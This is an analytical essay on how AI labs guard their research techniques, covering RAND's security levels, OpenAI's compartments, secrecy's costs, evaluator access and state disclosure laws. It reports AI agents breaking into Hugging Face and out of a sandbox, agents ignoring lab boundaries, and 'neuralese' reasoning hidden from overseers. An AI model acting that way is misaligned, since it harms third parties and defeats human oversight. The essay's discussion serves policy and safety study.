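Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND have made the most detailed attempt to work out what protection would require. They held a two-day workshop with ten experts in San Francisco in May 2025, and another ten contributed separately. They also conducted eight interviews. Most of the experts worked in security, and three specialised in human intelligence, which means getting information through people. The study lists only one expert under AI research and one under AI safety.

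The study describes 44 routes by which a technique could get out, 38 of them taken from RAND's earlier work on model weights. The six new ones include former employees, and staff who reveal something in conversation without realising the other person is after it.

The experts judged which routes were feasible for each of five classes of attacker, from an amateur with $1,000 to a state that spends up to $1 billion on one operation. They worried most about routes through people, including casual conversations and conference talks. They thought even the amateur could use several routes, including former employees, badly configured systems and carelessly stored passwords. These routes require little skill because they rely on the lab making a mistake or a person talking.

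The ratings show what the experts think is possible, not how often it happens. Each expert gave a yes-or-no answer, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale, so a high score means that most of the experts thought a route would work. Security specialists may worry more about human routes than AI researchers would, or they may understand them better. The list includes only one AI researcher, which is too few to tell.

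### RAND's five levels of security

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define a level of protection for each class of attacker. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | What it means for staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with up to $1,000 and a few days | Ordinary company security, with no barriers between teams |
| 2 | A professional with up to $10,000 and a few weeks | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it, and leavers go through a formal exit procedure |
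| 3 | Ten professionals with up to $1 million, or an insider | Each project has a code name, an access list and its own confidentiality agreement. The lab monitors staff for unusual behaviour and bans personal devices from research |
| 4 | An intelligence agency's standard operation, with up to $10 million | Two people must approve access to the most sensitive work. Staff have to report relationships and follow rules on travel, social media and remote work |
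| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation, with up to $1 billion | Staff on the most sensitive projects work on only one, in an isolated building. They need government clearance or similar vetting, and may have to live on site |

The study follows one request through five levels. A researcher who chooses training data wants to know how well another team's secret training recipe works with different kinds of data. At level 1, she opens that team's files and reads the whole recipe. At level 2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. At level 3, someone on the other team writes a version that leaves out the techniques, and the lab's systems log the transfer. At level 4, two people have to approve it, and her copy carries a hidden marker that would identify it if it leaked. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two of those researchers write the summary,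 a security officer checks it, and staff carry it between buildings by hand.

Compartments work well in this example because a summary answers her question. If the secret is a surprising fact that fits in one sentence, a useful summary may reveal it. She may also need to see the recipe to find out what she should have asked.

Compartments limit how much each person can reveal, though they don't make anyone less likely to leak. Suppose a lab has 2,000 people who each leak at a rate of 0.001 a year. There is an 86% chance that at least one of them leaks within a year, and if everyone knows everything, that leak could expose any of the lab's secrets. If the lab divides its secrets and staff into ten separate groups of 200, the chance of a leak somewhere is still 86%, but each secret's chance of leaking falls to 18%.

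Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many labs may already meet levels 1 and 2, and compare level 3 with what security-conscious defence contractors do. Levels 4 and 5 would take years to prepare and might require the government's help. The experts agreed that compartments and staff security are valuable, but disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing. People from intelligence agencies mostly considered these essential, while some cybersecurity specialists thought them unnecessary or too expensive.

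Level 3 is probably the most relevant for a lab that worries mainly about competitors, since it covers industrial espionage and disgruntled employees. But the easiest way for a competitor to learn a lab's techniques is to hire someone who works there, which none of the levels prevents. American courts can do little about what a recruit remembers, though compartments at least limit how much each employee knows.

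### What the labs have done

OpenAI's measures are the best documented, thanks to a July 2025 *Financial Times* report that other outlets summarised. Under a policy called "information tenting", employees can work only on projects they are cleared for, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. OpenAI also introduced biometric access controls and kept internal systems offline unless someone had approved a connection. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that while OpenAI was developing o1, only people cleared for the project could discuss it in shared parts of the office.

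OpenAI also vetted staff more thoroughly. It began tightening security in 2024 and sped up the effort after DeepSeek released its reasoning model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI said it wasn't responding to any single incident, Design & Reuse reports. The company also hired Dane Stuckey, formerly head of security at the software company Palantir, and appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the NSA, to its board.

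Some of these measures belong to RAND's levels 3 and 4, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI meets the rest of either level. They also can't tell how much the clearances helped protect o1. The method stayed private, as one would expect if the clearances worked, but rivals also had little reason to pursue it before they saw the results. The clearances haven't stopped leaks to the press, such as the one behind The Information's report on Astra. They also do nothing to prevent distillation, which OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of.

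Much less is public about other labs' rules for protecting techniques. Anthropic restricts access to certain floors, and Google DeepMind uses noncompetes and delays some papers, but their published security plans mainly cover model weights. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Anthropic's security in early 2025 was strong but "relatively ordinary" for a technology company. Anthropic's plan called for better protection against theft as its models became more capable.

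An ordinary mistake can also defeat careful planning. In March 2026, according to the newsletter *AI #162*, someone misconfigured Anthropic's content-management system and exposed internal documents, including information about a coming model. RAND's experts thought even an amateur could exploit this kind of failure.

Basic precautions are worth taking even if they don't stop every leak. A lab that let every employee read everything could find it harder to show in court that it had taken the reasonable steps that trade secret law requires.

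### What secrecy costs

At OpenAI, the new rules made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. One person told the *Financial Times* that "you either had everything or nothing" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). OpenAI later let more people know about particular parts of a project without giving them access to the rest. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the system frustrated some teams.

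None of these accounts estimates the delay. Aschenbrenner uses a figure of 10%, but only as an illustration. He argues that American labs should accept such a slowdown because slower progress that China can't copy is better than faster progress that it copies immediately. He acknowledges that a lab acting alone could fall behind its competitors.

How much a lab loses when security slows its research depends on where its rivals get their methods. Suppose a rival gets all its techniques from the leader, six months after the leader finds them. If security slows the leader by 10%, it has to keep its techniques secret for 6.7 months to maintain the same lead, which is only about three weeks longer. But if the rival does all its own research, the leader's security doesn't slow the rival at all, and the leader loses 1.2 months of progress every year.

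| Slowdown | How long secrets must last if the rival only copies (six months before) | Progress lost each year if the rival never copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7 months | 1.2 months |
| 25% | 8 months | 3 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 6 months |

Competing labs pursue some secrecy and some speed. A lab that is far ahead has the most to gain from secrecy, because its competitors have more to learn from it than it has from them. If several labs are equally advanced and would find the same techniques anyway, each has a strong reason to choose speed over secrecy.

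Duplicated work probably accounts for part of the slowdown. Suppose two teams need to fix the same training problem, and each would find the answer after 5.5 tests on average. If they aren't allowed to share results, they run 11 tests between them instead of 5.5. They can also repeat each other's failures, and the lab is unlikely to notice if no one can see both projects.

Hiring may suffer too, since many AI researchers are used to the openness of universities. RAND's level 5 would restrict the most sensitive techniques to people whom one country's government can clear, which would exclude many talented foreign researchers. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Amodei for ChinaTalk, was struck by how much Mandarin he heard at a leading AI conference. Design & Reuse notes concerns that the focus on Chinese espionage could encourage xenophobia in the industry.

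The only firm figure for a security-related delay comes from a problem other than keeping techniques private. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused training for two weeks and announced new security protocols after its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). That is about 4% of a year, but the pause happened once, whereas compartments slow people down every day.

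### AI assistants as insiders

AI could make techniques easier to protect by reducing the number of people who need to know them. If AI agents write the code and run the experiments, a small group can direct work that once took several teams. Dean expects this to let labs separate their staff much more strictly, and forecasts so few insiders by the end of 2027 partly for that reason.

The agents themselves need access, though. An assistant is most useful if it can search all of a lab's code and documents, but it may then show a restricted method to someone without clearance. An employee might ask why a training run is slow and get an answer based on another team's secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at frontier labs increasingly worry about this. If a lab trains an internal model on its own research, the model might also reveal a technique to people who can't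 open the original files.

To prevent this, a lab can give each assistant only the permissions of the person using it, and keep restricted techniques out of the training data of models that other staff use. The assistant then has less information to draw on and gives worse advice, so secrecy again slows research. RAND's level 4 goes further and bans coding assistants that run outside the lab's own systems.

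An agent may also ignore the limits a lab sets. OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, so a lab can't assume its agents will respect a boundary between two of its projects. OpenAI now monitors agents built on Astra for risky actions, including during training and evaluation, according to a news report published by Rep. Lieu's office.

Agents could also gather in one place know-how that used to be scattered among hundreds of people. A failed experiment that one researcher might half remember would be recorded in full in the agent's logs. A lab can guard those logs on a few servers, much as it guards its weights, whereas employees can take what they know to a competitor or share it at a party. But someone who copied the logs would get the failures and the reasoning behind each decision as well as the final method, far more than any one employee could remember.

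## Is it better for safety that techniques spread or that they stay private?

Secrecy can give a careful lab time to test its models before a rival catches up. The spread of techniques can keep any one company from gaining overwhelming power, and may let more people look for mistakes. Much depends on who learns the techniques. Outside safety researchers learn very little from gossip between labs, which helps competitors, whereas a confidential briefing can inform an evaluator without giving competitors much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who worked out how a lab could protect its techniques, take no position on which ones it should share. They call the question "highly contested" and think the answer may change as AI systems gain new abilities.

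### Time to be careful

Aschenbrenner thinks labs could protect their secrets if they tried, and he wants them to do so mainly to preserve time for safety work. In *Situational Awareness* he argues that an American lead of one or two years over China would leave a reasonable margin for making superintelligent AI safe. He thinks there would be no margin with a lead of one or two months, because each side would fear that a short pause could give the other a decisive military advantage.

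The size of the lead limits how much a lab can slow down. Suppose the leader works at half its rival's speed to test more thoroughly, and the rival relies on its own research. An 18-month lead then lasts three years, and a six-week lead lasts three months.

Techniques that spread to rival companies can also reach rival states, because each company that gets one adds people who could pass it on. At an illustrative rate of one leak a year for every thousand people who know a technique, one known to 200 people at a single lab has an 82% chance of not leaking within a year. If 200 people at each of four labs know it, that chance falls to 45%. A foreign intelligence service would also need to breach only the least secure of the four labs to steal it.

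Some techniques could be dangerous even if only a small group used them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a few people could use cheap post-training and prompting methods to make a model that anyone can download more capable.

This argument depends on the lab using its lead to be more careful. It could equally use the lead to build something more powerful before anyone can object. Leads of a year or more between American labs also haven't appeared so far, at least among public models.

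Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, adds that China will probably find out what American labs are doing even if they try to keep it secret. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (Kokotajlo, 2025) notes that the Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress but not from Stalin. On this view, secrecy mostly keeps research from people at home who might have stopped it. But the example also gives some support to secrecy, since the Soviet Union had good spies and still tested its first bomb four years after the United States did.

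### More eyes and more companies

Kokotajlo used to think openness was bad for humanity because it would start a race that someone reckless would win. He now thinks the labs are already racing about as hard as they can, so secrecy prevents little of that harm and causes some other harm. If a lab builds AI that matches the best human experts and keeps it secret, he expects a few dozen people to be responsible for checking whether it is trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. He guesses that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem.

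Kokotajlo is also worried about concentrated power. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* (2026), from his group, the AI Futures Project, argues that power will increasingly come from controlling the best AI systems. A company with no close rivals could secretly train its models to serve its own interests. If companies in several countries had equally good models, customers could switch, and people whose government used AI for propaganda might be able to consult a foreign system.

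Sharing techniques would not be enough to bring this about, because a company with ten times as much computing power would still be well ahead. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post also objected that power will belong to whoever chooses the AI's goals, and that a government that understood the stakes would take over that choice, whatever the public knew.

Spread also lets more companies build something dangerous. Suppose each lab with the most advanced methods has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If there are five such labs and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 23%. But if outside scrutiny cut each lab's chance to 1%, the combined risk would be 4.9%, about the same as for a single secretive lab. These numbers are invented, but people who disagree about openness often disagree about how much outside scrutiny would reduce each lab's risk.

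Most unpublished techniques spread through people, which does little to help outsiders scrutinize them. When a researcher moves from OpenAI to Meta, Meta may learn a training recipe, but academics don't. Spread through people makes it harder for one company to dominate, but it also adds risk by increasing the number of capable labs without much of the outside checking that publication would allow.

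### Methods that make models both safer and better

It is hard for labs to share safety methods and keep the rest private, because many methods improve both safety and the product. RLHF, for example, trains a model towards the answers people prefer. The same procedure makes the model safer when people prefer answers that refuse to help with a bomb, and makes it a better product when they prefer clearer explanations and working code, so a lab can't explain one use without explaining the other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit RLHF with improving both models' usability and their alignment (how well they do what their developers intend).

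Character training has the same difficulty. Shlegeris would like to know how labs combine it with the reinforcement learning that makes models more capable, because the details could affect whether a model learns to deceive its developers. But a pleasant personality attracts customers, and describing how the two kinds of training fit together would reveal a large part of a lab's post-training recipe.

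Even warning other labs about a technique can spread it. A lab that wants its rivals to promise not to use recurrent depth, the technique reported in OpenAI's Astra, has to tell them what it is. They will then ask why anyone would want it, and if the lab answers honestly, they will learn that it improves performance.

A lab can share some safety knowledge without revealing how it trained its models, such as a test for deception or a report that its agents broke out of a sandbox. By von Hippel's reasoning, labs should be willing to trade such knowledge because they lose little when a competitor's model is safer too. But while methods that make models better spread because rivals want them, a method that only costs money may go unused even after it is published.

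### Racing against an imagined rival

A lab that knows little about its competitors can end up racing against one that is much further away than the lab thinks. Ryan Greenblatt's source says this happened at OpenAI before o1. Shlegeris has also heard this, though perhaps from the same people.

Suppose a lab is ten months ahead but thinks it is two months ahead, and is willing to use its whole lead for testing. It will test for two months when it could have tested for ten without falling behind. If it instead overestimates its lead, it will test for so long that it loses first place, which is bad for the lab but not obviously bad for safety.

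The *AI 2040 transparency plan* applies this to "neuralese", in which a model reasons in internal numbers that people can't read. Many researchers would regret losing the ability to read a model's chain of thought, but each company has a reason to work on neuralese in case another does so first. If everyone could see everyone else's research, a company would know whether its competitors were working on neuralese. It would also gain little by going first, since competitors would get the method at once. If there were only confidential government audits, competitors wouldn't get the method this way, so going first would still be an advantage. A company that had started on neuralese might also try to persuade the auditors that it was harmless.

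Accurate information can also speed up a race. A lab that learns it is two months behind may cut its tests short. Kokotajlo once expected announcements of new abilities to have roughly this effect. Whether the information calms or alarms a lab presumably depends on what the lab assumed before.

Labs could correct some of these mistakes without revealing their training methods. Kokotajlo has proposed that once a company's models reach certain scores, it should publish the best results of its internal models. Competitors would then learn how far ahead the company was, but also that something it had tried was working. Labs now get some of this information through gossip, so a lab that stops its staff from talking to friends elsewhere may protect its methods but know less about its rivals.

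### What outside evaluators get to see

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent several months in 2026 on a report about the risk of AI companies losing control of their systems. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), by a METR employee, describes how trade secrets limited this work. METR had to explain in advance why each piece of information it hoped to publish was relevant to that risk. It couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group within METR could discuss all of them. One employee, who was testing systems inside a company, spent three weeks concealing what he knew in meetings with his own manager.

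When METR asked about neuralese, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all said they didn't use designs that allowed it. By September, the press was reporting that some of Astra's reasoning might be hidden. OpenAI's answer may have been true at the time, but a questionnaire is a poor way to track research that changes every month.

METR also investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked why the company had provided data from only a limited period, whether it had refused any requests from METR or Redwood Research, and how it had assessed the effect of recurrent depth on oversight.

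### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Three weeks later, news came out that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. On 9 October the company said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026). OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't say what information was involved.

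The researchers gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*:

- Korbak was METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that OpenAI was still writing the relevant policies while the investigation was under way.
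- Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. By the letter's account, senior people at OpenAI supported this, and he took sensitive details out of documents before sharing them.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, which it failed to do. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

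All three deny leaking the story about Astra's design to The Information. They say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Outsiders can't check his account or OpenAI's without knowing which rules the company thinks they broke. Both accounts may be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing sincere safety work. Balesni's task was especially awkward because he had to discuss with competitors what models should not do, and those competitors might want to do it.

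In the letter, Korbak and colleagues are mainly concerned about the staff who remain. They argue that if OpenAI can dismiss people for conduct that seemed normal a month earlier, employees won't know what is allowed and will stop raising concerns or talking to outside experts. This could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, because cautious people who are unsure of the rules also avoid conduct that is allowed. Nobody appears to have measured whether staff now say less. OpenAI replies that it can't do its work without a high degree of trust, and a lab that doubted its own staff might well give evaluators less access.

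The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR. It hasn't done so, and on 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers these agreements much weaker than the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that other safety researchers were disappointed too.

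### What disclosure rules would reveal about methods

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires companies to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months on risks from models they use internally. Shlegeris mentions it as a weak form of transparency, but he won't see the reports himself. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers removed the internal assessments from the bill's public disclosure rules. The state receives summaries and must keep them confidential. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections.

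California's SB 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face break-in, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI originally opposed the law but asked the state in August to strengthen it. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A company can comply with such rules without publishing its training methods.

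Kokotajlo and the policy writer Dean Ball proposed somewhat more transparency in Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*. Kokotajlo's later proposal, total research transparency, goes much further. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, companies would publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, but data centres that serve customers would stay private.

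| Measure | Who learns from it | What it reveals about methods |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 reports on internal use | State officials | Probably very little |
| Ball and Kokotajlo's rules | Everyone | New abilities, intended behaviour and the safety argument, but not the recipe |
| Embedded assessors | Chosen evaluators | Anything from a little to a lot, depending on their access |
| Total research transparency | Everyone, including rivals | Nearly all code, experiments and designs |

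Ball and Kokotajlo's rules would give rivals more than the table shows, because learning that a new ability exists can be very useful to a lab that doubted it was possible.

A proposed agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development includes total research transparency. Outsiders could buy computing time in the research data centres and run experiments on unfinished models. The weights, some of the data and some settings would stay hidden, and a limit of about one megabyte a second on outgoing data would make the weights harder to steal. At that speed, 2 terabytes of weights would take 23 days to copy. The 20 kilobytes that Dean counts as a lab's most useful recent information would take a fiftieth of a second, so the limit wouldn't protect techniques, and it isn't meant to.

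The *AI 2040 transparency plan* estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under this system. About 47% would leak if researchers worked inside a secure site but could go home, and 14% if they couldn't leave or communicate with anyone outside. The plan calls these figures very rough and says its writers are not security experts.

If methods kept improving threefold a year, and the percentages apply to the logarithm of that improvement, a secret project that did no research of its own would be 1.4 times less efficient than the leaders after a year of total transparency. It would be 2.6 times less efficient if researchers were confined to the site. The strictest secrecy would therefore put the project less than a factor of two further behind after one year, and about a factor of 3.2 after two. The plan accepts the smaller lead that comes with transparency on the grounds that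 bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects.

It also acknowledges that if companies had to publish every result, they might avoid research that could make them look bad. The METR employee likes the idea but thinks it would wipe out much of the companies' intellectual property and give up a large part of America's lead. The employee expects the world to settle for something more limited, based on outside audits.

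### If AI systems do most of the research

Labs' leads could grow if AI systems take over research. A lab with better AI systems doing its research would make faster progress and have fewer people who could leak its methods. If it also delayed releases, as Shlegeris thinks it might, rivals would have no product to study. Kokotajlo expects leaders to keep such systems secret because they fear a public backlash, faster competitors or a government shutdown.

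Several things could still shorten a lead. Competition and the need for revenue push labs to release models quickly. Anthropic held back its Mythos model but still published test results a month after staff began using it. Rivals would also have AI researchers, and would invent more techniques independently. In the earlier example with five rivals, the first rival to get a technique took 2.4 months on average. If all leaks stopped but independent invention became three times as fast, that average would fall to 1.6 months. Theft could also end a lead at once. Aschenbrenner's worst fear is that China steals the weights of a model that can do AI research, because it would then have the leader's whole staff of AI researchers.

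A lead of the same number of months can become far more important when research speeds up. Suppose one lab is four months ahead of its rival when its AI systems triple the speed of its research. By the time the rival reaches the same point and speeds up too, the leader has made as much progress as would previously have taken 12 months. The rival is still four months behind, but the difference between their models is three times as large as before.

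Outsiders would have the same problem as the rival. Shlegeris estimates that he is 2.5 months behind a lab's employees, a delay he finds tolerable today. He thinks that if progress became very fast, such a delay could make much of his research irrelevant, and the public might hear about decisions too late to change them. If progress tripled in speed, each quarterly report to California would cover nine months of progress at today's pace.
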